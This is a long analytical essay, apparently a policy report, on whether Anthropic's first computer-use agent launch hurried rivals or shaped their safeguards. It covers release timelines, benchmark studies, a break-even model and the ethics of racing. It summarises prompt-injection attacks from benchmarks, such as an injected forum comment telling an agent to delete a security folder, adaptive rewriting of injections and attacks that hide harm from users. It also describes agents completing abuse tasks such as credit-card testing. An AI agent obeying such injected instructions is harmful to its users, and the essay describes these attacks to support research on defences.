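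Along with the sequel, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. Amodei wants the law to require every company at the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic took these steps without any guarantee that rivals would follow, nine months after it had played down the value of acting alone. The delay was a matter of weeks, which is a significant but survivable setback on Amodei's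 account of the gaps between laboratories.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay it announced. The company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* sees the same problem with any agreement between companies or countries, since a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An agreement about releases would be much easier to police. If frontier laboratories had agreed in 2024 to keep computer-use agents in limited previews until they had published attack success rates, anyone with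 an internet connection could have checked whether they complied.

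## Whether the first launch changed what rivals shipped

Google previewed its browser agent 50 days after Anthropic's launch, and OpenAI released one 93 days after. These dates don't show that Anthropic influenced its rivals, because they would look the same if all three companies had been building such agents independently and Anthropic had finished first. To show influence, we need evidence that a rival did something it would not otherwise have done. Anthropic's launch could have changed when rivals released their agents, how well they protected users, or how easy and respectable it was to release such an agent.

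| Agent | First report of development | Release | Days after 22 October 2024 | Who could use it | Default safeguards | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer-use beta | None known | 22 October 2024 | 0 | Any developer | Misuse classifiers; isolation and confirmation left to developers | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| browser-use | None known | 31 October 2024 | 9 | Anyone | Almost none; optional list of permitted sites | User's choice |
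| Project Mariner | 26 October 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 50 | Invited testers | Active tab only; confirmation before purchases | Gemini 2.0 |
| Operator | 7 February 2024 | 23 January 2025 | 93 | ChatGPT Pro subscribers | Remote browser, confirmations, watch mode, injection monitor, blocked sites | Model built on GPT-4o |
| Manus | None known; work began October 2024 | 6 March 2025 | 135 | Invited users | Isolated cloud machine; pauses for passwords | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen |
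| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | None known, apart from Mariner | 7 October 2025 | 350 | Any developer | Check on every action; approval for sensitive ones | Gemini 2.5 |
| OpenClaw | None known | November 2025 | 375–404 | Anyone | Few; main session runs outside any sandbox | User's choice |

The safeguards do not improve steadily with time. Operator, released 93 days after the first launch, had the fullest set, while OpenClaw, released more than a year after it, had very few. The developer's size and reputation predict the safeguards better than the release date does, and the main exception is Anthropic's own beta.

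### Release dates

No release schedule from before 22 October 2024 is public for any of these agents. A release ahead of such a schedule would be the clearest proof that Anthropic hurried a rival.

OpenAI and Google had both started work before the launch, so Anthropic did not give either company the idea. The launch could still have hurried them, since 50 days is enough time to move up the release of a preview, though not to build an agent from scratch.

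For OpenAI, there is some evidence of the opposite effect, since it reportedly delayed its agent over prompt injection while Anthropic's was already available.

Only browser-use, Manus and OpenClaw may have begun after the launch, and OpenClaw came too late to be much evidence of its influence. Browser-use and Manus both date from October 2024, but so many agents appeared around then that the timing is weak evidence too. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 agents of all kinds from 2024, about half of them deployed in the second half of the year. That is five or six a month, so some would have appeared soon after the launch date even if Anthropic had launched nothing. Developers had been releasing agents at a growing rate since early 2023, probably because the general models behind them were improving, though the increase may be partly an effect of the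 search, which began in August 2024 and would have found recent products more easily.

Not every frontier laboratory followed. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise AI browsing agents, notes that Elon Musk's company xAI had no such agent when the researchers chose which to test. If Anthropic's launch put pressure on its rivals, xAI, which was well funded, still went over a year without releasing one.

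The launch almost certainly did not cause Google or OpenAI to build an agent, though it might have brought either company's release forward by a few weeks. It is somewhat more likely to have prompted browser-use, although its founders do not say so.

### Where the safeguards came from

Confirmation requests spread among the frontier laboratories. Google built them into Mariner, and OpenAI into Operator. Anthropic had recommended them first, but it left developers to add them and did not put them in a browser agent of its own until August 2025.

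Asking for approval before a purchase is also such an obvious precaution that three companies could easily have thought of it separately. A distinctive safeguard that appears in several products is better evidence of influence.

The more distinctive safeguards came from Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI's watch mode, for example, pauses the agent when the user leaves a sensitive page. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Five had some mode for watching critical actions live, including OpenAI's products and Neon, a browser from the Norwegian company Opera.

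Monitoring for prompt injection also developed mostly at companies other than Anthropic. Anthropic's first classifiers checked for misuse by customers, while OpenAI's monitor checked for attacks on customers. Google described its check on each agent action eight months before Anthropic's appeared in Chrome, and OpenAI published an attack success rate seven months before Anthropic published one for a browser agent. Google also went further on site limits than Anthropic had in 2024 by restricting its agent to sites related to the task.

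Neither this order of events nor the release dates prove that Anthropic copied OpenAI or Google, or that they copied Anthropic. Each company had its own testers, who would have found many of the same problems. Companies also have little reason to credit a competitor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes that agent's safeguards as "expanding on robust controls from Operator's research preview". This traces the safeguards to OpenAI's own earlier product but does not explain where Operator's controls came from.

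Some good ideas hardly spread. ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request it sends, so a website can check that the visitor is OpenAI's agent. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent among the 30 they studied that did this, and six used browser identification that made them look like ordinary human visitors. The AI Agent Index records that OpenAI also launched the agent with memory switched off. Competitors can easily see both measures, so ignorance cannot explain why they did not spread more widely, but a developer gains little from making its agent easier for websites to block.

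### What independent tests found

Tests by outsiders can show whether these differences in safeguards mattered. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran agents on a virtual desktop connected to copies of a forum, a file-sharing service and a chat program. In a typical test, the user asks the agent to install software by following instructions on the forum, where an attacker has posted a comment saying the agent must first delete a security folder. The 864 tests combine nine ordinary tasks with 24 attacks, using two versions of each task and two of each attack.

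The researchers started each agent on the page with the injected text, so that an agent that navigated poorly would not appear safe because it never got there. They ran each test three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. A program checked whether the harm had occurred. OS-Harm, another 2025 benchmark for desktop agents, uses a language model to judge the outcome, and Liao and colleagues object that an injection might mislead the judge too.

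Attacks succeeded against Operator 7.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.2 per cent for Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42.9 per cent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers tested Operator again with a simulated user who approved everything, its rate rose to 30.9 per cent, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Nearly all of Operator's advantage over the earlier Claude model therefore came from the checks OpenAI had built around it. The 7.6 per cent figure generously assumes a user who stops every attack that Operator flags. But the comparison suggests that OpenAI had good reason to complain about Anthropic leaving such checks to its customers.

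The tests also show that an agent's incompetence can protect its user. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent tried to carry out the attacker's instructions in 74.4 per cent of tests, more than twice as often as it succeeded. Liao and colleagues later chose 50 of the most effective attacks and had agents complete each task from the beginning. The attacks succeeded 50 per cent of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 83 per cent of the time against the much more capable Opus 4.5. The researchers attributed the increase to the newer model's better ability to navigate and complete tasks. Opus 4.6 detected the injection in half of the cases, and the attacks' success rate against it was 50 per cent. A developer that counted only successful attacks on a weak agent could badly underestimate what the same attacks would do to a stronger one.

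By then Anthropic was ahead of its rivals on other tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which analysed a public competition, required each attack to cause harm and hide it from the user. In the computer-use scenarios, 1.1 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 16.2 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those in *RedTeamCUA*, partly because they include every failed attempt by 464 participants of varying skill. The 50 attacks in *RedTeamCUA* had already worked well on other agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* found a similar ranking in its browser tests, with Opus 4.6 the most resistant model. Indirect attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 62.2 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had developed them using OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

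These gaps should have been smaller if Anthropic's example had led rivals to protect their models equally well. The competition's organisers concluded that resistance depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. This helps explain why the protection did not spread as easily as a confirmation button, since rivals can see the button by using the product but can't see how Anthropic trained Claude.

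Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences against well-known attacks became somewhat similar. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) took attack techniques from earlier research, rewrote them by hand and tested them in browser tasks with several steps. None of 140 attempts worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its instructions told it to follow any notices it saw on a page, so the protection seems to come from its training. Both models did much worse when the attacks were in add-on files for programming agents, where the most effective method succeeded 100 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 per cent against GPT-5.4. Both companies had apparently trained their models against the most publicised browser attacks. The published research would have encouraged this even if neither company had learned from the other.

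Resistance to known attacks is also weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took injections from real websites and had a program rewrite each one after every failed attempt, guided by the agent's response. The original injections succeeded on a few per cent of tasks, but the rewritten ones worked 78.8 per cent of the time on average across the agents. Some models could identify an injection when asked to look for one but still followed it during a task. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which sells a rival browser agent and benefits if others look vulnerable, but the high average suggests that no developer has solved the problem.

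The companies also differ on what an agent should refuse to do for its own user. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked browser agents to fill in an online survey intended for people. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 trials, after finding in the consent form that the survey needed authentic human responses. Anthropic's Claude completed five of ten surveys in the basic version, but refused all 30 when the survey itself asked for human answers. Gemini was therefore the strictest agent about surveys, although Google's models had done worst against injections.

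In *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), the security company hCaptcha tested five agents on 20 kinds of abuse, such as trying lists of credit card numbers and resetting another person's password. Anthropic's computer-use tool and Manus each completed all 18 of their counted cases. ChatGPT Atlas completed 16 of 19, Perplexity's Comet 15 of 18 and Google's computer-use model 14 of 16. hCaptcha sells software that detects such agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it supports them mainly with short extracts from its testers' notes. The small differences between agents mean little, but the test gives no sign that Anthropic had set a standard for refusing misuse a year after the first launch.

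### What developers disclosed

The two editions of the AI Agent Index allow a broader comparison. Of the 67 agents in the 2024 edition, 13 had a published safety policy, five had published results from internal safety tests and six had results from external ones. In the 2025 edition, developers cited a safety framework for 15 of 30 agents, but still only five had disclosed internal safety results and three had documented external testing.

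The share with a safety policy rose from 19 to 50 per cent, while the share with external tests went from 9 to 10 per cent. The first increase partly reflects how the researchers chose the agents. The 2024 edition included many academic projects. The 2025 edition selected widely used products and agents from important developers, and counted signing an industry-wide safety pledge as one sign of importance. Such companies are more likely to have a written policy and the money for external testing, which makes the lack of progress on testing more striking.

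Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Nine agents had no documented guardrails, and seven had documented defences against prompt injection. Only four had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than its underlying model: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight topics, while Manus had information on one.

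Comet shows how little a later developer had to adopt from earlier ones. Perplexity introduced it in July 2025, according to the reference list of *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), after OpenAI had published detailed tests of Operator. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing. Once the user had given Comet a task, it carried on without asking for approval. Perplexity knew about prompt injection, since it had published research on resisting it.

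Safety policies spread quite differently, according to Amodei. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy and that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". The transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, presents this as an example of Anthropic leading the industry. "All" is an exaggeration if it includes everyone who sells agents, since half of those in the 2025 Index cited no safety framework. But the claim is fairly strong for the frontier laboratories, which adopted its distinctive format soon after Anthropic published the policy.

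The same thing did not happen with agents, partly because Anthropic gave rivals much less to copy. Its scaling policy was a public document that another company could adapt, but its October 2024 launch revealed little about the safeguards. Testing an agent is also expensive and may produce embarrassing results, while a company can publish a framework before it has any results to report. Amodei added in the same talk that "Sometimes they do something great and we follow them", which better describes what happened with confirmations and published test results.

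Anthropic's first launch probably had a small effect on rivals' safeguards, most clearly as an example of what to avoid. OpenAI's employees treated the launch as a warning, and OpenAI released an agent with more protection, though it might have done so anyway. The evidence that rivals followed Anthropic's good example is weak. Safeguards became more common among the three frontier laboratories, but Anthropic adopted several after its rivals had, and smaller developers often adopted very few.

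### Models, code and reputation

Anthropic also affected other agents by supplying models to their developers. Almost all the agents in the 2025 Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own. Anthropic's considerable influence here came from selling Claude as a general model, as it did to Manus, and not from the first launch.

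Anthropic's demonstration code was a more direct contribution and probably saved some developers time, but it did not become the standard foundation for open-source agents. The collection that contained it had 7,100 GitHub stars by the end of 2024, according to the AI Agent Index. Only weeks later, browser-use, which worked differently, had about 25,000.

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, did become a standard. By the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found support for it in 20 of the 30 agents. The influence is easy to trace because a developer that supports the protocol has to follow Anthropic's design. But the protocol was separate from computer use and spread because it lets agents do more. Its adoption shows that rivals were willing to copy Anthropic when copying made their products more useful.

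Anthropic's launch also gave rivals a public score to beat on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and OpenAI beat it in January. The launch may have made the benchmark more prominent, but it did not start the competition, because other systems already had scores. There was no comparable competition over safety at the time. By the end of 2025, developers had reported results on tests of ability for nine of the 30 agents but had disclosed internal safety results for only five.

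Gray Swan, an AI security company, later ran something closer to a shared safety test, the competition in which Opus 4.5 did so well. The competition did not require Anthropic to release its agent first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios. Gray Swan gave participating laboratories the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and gave the complete set to the British and American government institutes. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, so companies can learn a lot from one another's failures.

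Public use did provide information about attacks that simulations cannot. Chen and colleagues built 32,187 of their test pages around injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. This is good evidence that a widely used agent can collect useful information about attacks. But it comes from a period when several companies had agents on the market, and it does not depend on a cautious developer having launched first.

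The effect on reputation is the hardest to judge. A company that releases a risky product second can point out that a more cautious competitor has already done so, and journalists may treat the new product as another entrant in an existing market. Zaremba's complaint about a double standard suggests that OpenAI's leaders thought about this. If he was right, Anthropic's reputation helped normalise such agents. But the launch could also have made OpenAI's position harder, because reviewers could compare Operator with an existing product and criticise it for weaker protection.

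Nobody has measured either effect, and they may have largely cancelled out. The first launch probably made computer-use agents seem somewhat more normal, but there is only circumstantial evidence that this changed what any rival released. The launch also had little effect on the supply of models and code, since most of what rivals used from Anthropic was either already on sale or unrelated to computer use.

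## Whether the argument holds when every developer uses it

A launch can be replaceable and still set an example if rivals respond by protecting users better but keep their release dates. A company may plan to release its agent when the model is ready and decide on some safeguards only in the last few weeks. If a competitor's agent comes out during those weeks, the company can add a confirmation button without moving the date. The launch may also affect rivals differently. One large company with a fixed schedule is enough to make the first launch replaceable, while another that is still deciding its plans may follow the example.

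The combination is less likely for safeguards that take a lot of work. A company that decides to copy a monitor for injected instructions has to build and test one, so it will probably release later, which the cautious developer should welcome. The worry is that a rival might instead respond to the launch by leaving out safeguards to release sooner. Whether the launch was worthwhile depends on how large these effects are.

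### A break-even calculation

The effects can go into one sum:

Net benefit = s·h·M + R − Δ·h − D

Here h is the harm that rivals' agents do each month, and s is the share of it that the launch prevents through learning and example. M is the number of months until rivals would have adopted the same measures anyway. R is the harm avoided when people use the cautious developer's agent instead of a more dangerous one. Δ is the number of months by which the launch hurries rivals, and D is the harm that the launch itself causes.

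Suppose rivals' agents do 100 units of harm a month and the launch prevents 5 per cent of that for 24 months, or 120 units in total. Nobody switches from a more dangerous agent, so R is zero, and the launch itself does 10 units of harm. The net benefit is then 110 units, which the launch would cancel by bringing rivals' releases forward by 1.1 months. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small acceleration can cancel two years of modest improvement. The table gives the net benefit for other values of s and Δ.

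| Share of harm prevented (s) | No hurry | Half a month | One month | Two months | Break-even hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | −60 | −110 | −210 | None |
| 1% | 14 | −36 | −86 | −186 | 0.14 months |
| 5% | 110 | 60 | 10 | −90 | 1.1 months |
| 10% | 230 | 180 | 130 | 30 | 2.3 months |

The top left figure assumes only the replaceability claim. Rivals release their agents on the same dates with the same safeguards, and nobody switches to the safer product, so the launch brings no benefit and a loss of D. Even if a developer predicts with complete accuracy that others will release the same thing, that prediction cannot justify a launch on safety grounds.

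Suppose a developer waits for a rival to launch first. It hurries nobody, but it has less influence and prevents only 3 per cent of the harm. By the same sum, its net benefit is 62 units, compared with 10 if it goes first, prevents 5 per cent and causes one month of hurry. When the influence lasts 24 months, each month of hurry cancels about 4.2 percentage points of s, so a developer that wants to go first should expect that doing so will make its example considerably more persuasive.

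Treating h as constant is a simplification that affects the result. Early agents have few users and run on weaker models, so an extra month of exposure then may do much less than 100 units of harm. But if the hurry also brings every later version forward, the extra month comes when agents are capable and widely used. The share s can also be negative. If rivals conclude that a respected company has made it acceptable to leave isolation to customers, and this adds 1 per cent to the harm from their agents, the launch loses 34 units even if no rival releases sooner.

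The sum leaves out the benefits of agents. Someone who thinks agents save people a lot of time will count an earlier release partly as a gain. That is a reasonable argument for selling a useful product, but it applies equally to a developer with no rivals.

### The ethics of "if I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before AI companies used it. A well-known example is Bernard Williams's case of George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the laboratory will stay open and the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with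 more zeal.

Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges actions only by how much happiness or suffering results, must say that George should obviously accept the job. On that view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. He objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that someone who treats a deep commitment as one more item in the calculation loses their integrity. He does not claim that the utilitarian answer must be wrong. According to *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, critics complain that he offers little help with how George should decide.

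George has a better excuse than an AI developer does. The laboratory has one vacancy, so if he takes it, the zealous chemist does not. The market for agents has no such limit, and Anthropic's launch did not take a place that OpenAI would have filled. R is large for George because his acceptance removes the worse alternative, whereas a developer gets R only from people who choose its agent over a more dangerous one. George's colleague also knows who will get the job if George refuses, while a developer has to guess what rivals will do. Finally, George would do good by working slowly, but a developer must work faster than its rivals to launch first.

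Williams also considers whether George's choice might set a precedent, and dismisses the idea because George is not a public figure. That reason doesn't apply to a frontier laboratory, which is one. Williams observes that people tend to treat what someone has done as permissible, even when their own circumstances are different. A rival makes this mistake when it copies a careful company's launch without the precautions, and the careful company should expect this to happen.

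A defender might reply that the rival is to blame for its own carelessness, and Williams would largely agree. In his other case, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to spare nineteen if a visitor kills one. If the visitor refused and the captain claimed that this left him no alternative, Williams writes, the captain would be lying. By the same reasoning, each developer is responsible for its own launch, whatever the others do. Anthropic therefore cannot pass responsibility for its launch to OpenAI by predicting what OpenAI would have done.

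Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to the excuse in a 1975 paper, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He too discusses a scientist who takes a job in weapons research because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he accepts the excuse when the choice makes no difference. He thinks such cases are rarer than people suppose, writing that the argument "often is defeated by consideration of alternatives and side effects, especially spirals".

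A scientist who refuses a weapons job might do something more useful with the time, while the applicant who would replace him might not. Refusing on principle can also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, whereas an applicant's rejection would not. And someone who refuses can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects may be tiny for an obscure scientist with a family to support, but they would have been large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. Anthropic is closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist, because journalists and competitors pay attention to what it releases and what it holds back.

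Glover also addresses the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if that fraction is imperceptible by itself, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

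The argument holds for some effects of a launch but not others. Once one frontier laboratory has released a computer-use agent, the public has access to one, and a second launch does not change that. Glover treats voting the same way, since an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. But investment, public acceptance and pressure on competitors build up gradually. If launches by ten developers together cause more dangerous agents to arrive a year earlier, each developer has contributed more than a month on average, even if nobody can detect the effect of any one launch.

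Glover and Williams disagree most about refusing to take part. Glover discusses a principle he takes from Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. He replies that people who follow it may avoid taking part in a wrong but leave someone else worse off. He admires the character of those who refuse, but doesn't think this makes their decision right.

Some critics of Anthropic argue, in the spirit of Solzhenitsyn, that companies should not build AI that could cause human extinction even if a worse company would, much as a person should not commit one murder to prevent an assassin from committing two. They defend this rule partly by its results, because people who weigh the consequences case by case tend to misjudge them in their own favour. A common reply is that the prohibition on murder works because nearly everyone observes it, whereas if one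 laboratory held back, the others would keep racing. The reply is fair, but it justifies an exception by what rivals do, and those rivals may be making the same exception.

### When each developer cites the others

Suppose two companies would both prefer to wait six months before launching a computer-use agent. Each expects the other to launch, so both launch, and both forecasts come true. If each had expected the other to wait, both would have waited, and those forecasts would have been right too. Each company was right about its rival only because both acted on their forecasts.

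A company that launches because its rivals will can look like one that would launch whatever they did, because it wants the revenue. The difference would show if its rivals credibly promised to wait. If the company would launch anyway, its rivals' plans are not its real reason. A company that sincerely relies on the replaceability claim should welcome the promise and wait too. It should also be seeking such an agreement, as Amodei did in September 2026.

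Glover's spirals describe how this develops over time. When people sell a falling currency, confidence drops and more people sell. One sale has almost no effect on the total but adds slightly to the pressure on everyone else to sell. Similarly, a launch can show investors that the product is possible and make the next developer more confident in its forecast, and that developer's launch can do the same for the one after. The sum above includes only part of this, because Δ covers the hurry a launch causes directly but not the further launches that follow.

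Glover doubts that it helps to object by asking what would happen if every developer used the argument. He takes from the philosopher David Lyons the point that the answer depends on how fully one describes the action. "What if every developer launched a risky agent?" sounds bad, but the developer is proposing to launch only when an equally capable rival would do so anyway. Lyons would argue that if everyone followed that rule, the result would be no worse than if one developer did. Glover adds that ignoring how others will actually behave can be disastrous, as when a country disarms alone because it would be good if every country disarmed.

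Under this argument, a developer is justified in launching if a rival would launch anyway, but whether the rival would do so depends on whether it follows the same rule. If all developers follow the rule, they could all launch or all wait without breaking it, so it doesn't help them choose. A stricter condition would be more useful, such as the one in OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which applies only after a rival has released something.

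Suppose four companies' agents each do 25 units of harm a month. A joint delay of three months avoids 300 units. A company that delays alone avoids at most 75, and less if its customers go to the other three, but it bears all the losses from its delay. Each company can truthfully say that its restraint would achieve little. Each can also describe itself as the cautious one, count its own agent under D and the other three under h, and conclude that its launch improves matters. The four conclusions cannot all be right, because each agent counts as careful in its own developer's calculation and as careless in the other three.

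Fairness matters here too. Glover compares someone who stays at home on election day with someone who stops helping to push a car uphill. Only the second person makes the work harder for everyone else, so Glover sees no unfairness in staying at home. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that people who care about fairness may object even when nobody bears an extra burden. A developer that launches while others hold back is like the person who stops pushing, because the others lose customers and find it harder to keep holding back.

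Glover ends his paper by suggesting, half as a joke, that when the excuse is sound, it may be better not to publicise it, because other people will use it badly. This is a serious problem for AI companies. A careful developer that publicly explains why it had to launch gives every less careful one a respectable justification. Keeping the reasoning secret would be worse in other ways, since outsiders could not check whether it was true. A developer can avoid both problems by publishing the facts behind its forecast, such as why it believes a rival is weeks from launching, so that other companies cannot borrow the conclusion without the evidence.

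### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would cut safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. At a level of 0.7, the project has a 70 per cent chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster.

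The teams also differ from a single cautious planner because they care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e. When e is zero, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and when e is one, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level multiplied by e, the difference in value between its own success and a rival's. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The gain and loss are equal when safety is µ/(e·n), and no team can then do better by changing only its own level. If µ/(e·n) is more than one, every team chooses complete safety.

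With µ and e both equal to one, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving enmity lowers the risk to 60 per cent for five teams and eliminates it for two. If the two teams at full enmity know each other's ability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they make the race safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

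In this model, "better us than them" expresses enmity between developers. A developer that considers its rivals' success almost as bad as a disaster has the strongest reason to give up its precautions to beat them, and the belief is dangerous even if every team holds it sincerely. A cautious developer that enters the race also usually increases the risk, unless it persuades the others to merge, cooperate or care less about who wins.

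The percentages do not apply to computer-use agents because that market, unlike the model, has no single winner. A company that came second could still sell its agent, and each agent's faults harm its own users whether or not it was first. Losing therefore matters less, and developers are less tempted to cut corners. In a later version of the model, luck decides part of the outcome. When luck matters a great deal, skimping on safety brings too little advantage to be worthwhile, so the race is safe. Knowing rivals' abilities increases the danger only when small advantages nearly always decide the race. Otherwise, it is safer for developers to reveal what they can do.

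### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer may launch too early even without competitive pressure. Suppose five developers want only what is best for the public, and a launch would be harmful. Each studies the question independently and has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the launch is a good idea. The probability that at least one of them launches is 67 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The group acts on the judgement of its most optimistic member, and the risk of a harmful launch grows with the number of members who can act alone.

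This gives the replaceability claim some support, because someone will probably release the agent even if most developers correctly think it unwise. But by the same reasoning, a developer that is about to go first should suspect that it is too optimistic if others with similar abilities and information have held back. In October 2024 this reason for doubt was fairly weak, because Anthropic could not easily tell whether OpenAI and Google were holding back or had not finished their agents.

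A developer can reduce the problem by asking people outside the company and giving weight to the majority view. One grant-maker tried this in 2023 before funding better measurements of what language-model agents could do, which might also have sped up the agents' development. It surveyed 47 experienced people working on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and 30 replied. Twenty-five thought the funding would be positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. A critic objected that an independent party should have run the survey, since the grant-maker had chosen the respondents and had influence over funding in their field. Still, the grant-maker consulted people who might say no before it acted. Anthropic's outside testers did not give a verdict like this on the first launch.

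### Slowing down or sharing information

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in December 2022 that people worried about AI had given up too quickly on slowing it down. She pointed out that societies have held back many technologies that looked valuable, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people and much of nuclear power. Some of this restraint spread across countries without a formal agreement. She also disputed calling AI development an arms race. The winner of an arms race gains something, but if the technology is likely enough to destroy whoever builds it, a country or company has no reason to race even when its rival does.

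Her second argument applies better to very powerful AI than to browser agents. A developer still collects the subscription fee when its agent deletes a user's email, so it has much less self-interested reason to stop. Her historical examples are more relevant, though small teams can build a browser agent in days, which isn't true of cloning a person. Delaying the large companies' polished products for a few months is much easier than preventing all such agents, and it would still keep agents from most ordinary users during that time.

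Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI risk, made nearly the opposite case in 2023. He argued that openly sharing what language-model agents can and cannot do reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it attracts investment. His reasons were that companies that underestimate their models will not protect them properly, and that governments tend to react to visible abilities. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

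Christiano also thought that faster progress on agents might do little harm. At the time, companies were spending billions on larger models and comparatively little on turning them into agents. If that continued, a small investment later could produce a sudden jump in ability. Early work would use up some of the easy improvements, and he guessed that speeding up progress by one day would slow later progress by half a day, when time would be more valuable. If the same were true of rivals' computer-use agents, the break-even point in the invented example would double to 2.2 months.

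His other reason was that an agent built from a language model works in steps people can read, which makes it easier to supervise than a system trained as a whole to reach a goal. A commenter on his essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model*, expected developers to rely instead on more end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on complete tasks, but still thought sharing information was good overall. The commenter's prediction has partly come true for computer-use agents, because the frontier laboratories trained the models themselves to operate a screen instead of assembling the agents from simple, separate parts.

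Christiano's argument supports publishing test results much more than it supports launching a product. He was uncertain whether faster progress on agents was good, and he strongly discouraged anyone from deliberately speeding it up to improve safety. A company can tell governments and researchers what its agent does, including how often attacks succeed, without selling it. In October 2024 Anthropic instead released its agent without publishing an attack success rate. A defender of the launch can answer that trying a product convinces people more than reading a report. This is probably true of the general public, but it is less true of rival laboratories and government testers, whose decisions matter more for safeguards.

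### How much one developer's restraint would change

Many people who take AI risk seriously still doubt that Anthropic would achieve much by stopping alone. One machine-learning researcher who gave up work on AI capabilities could not say, about ten years later, whether it had slowed anyone down. Another defence of Anthropic supposes that catastrophe has a 15 per cent chance if Anthropic builds human-level AI first and a 30 per cent chance if another company does, so Anthropic seems to halve the risk by competing. But the difference between these figures does not measure the benefit of competing, because Anthropic might not be first even if it took part, other companies would go on building such systems if it were, and the competition might bring the danger forward.

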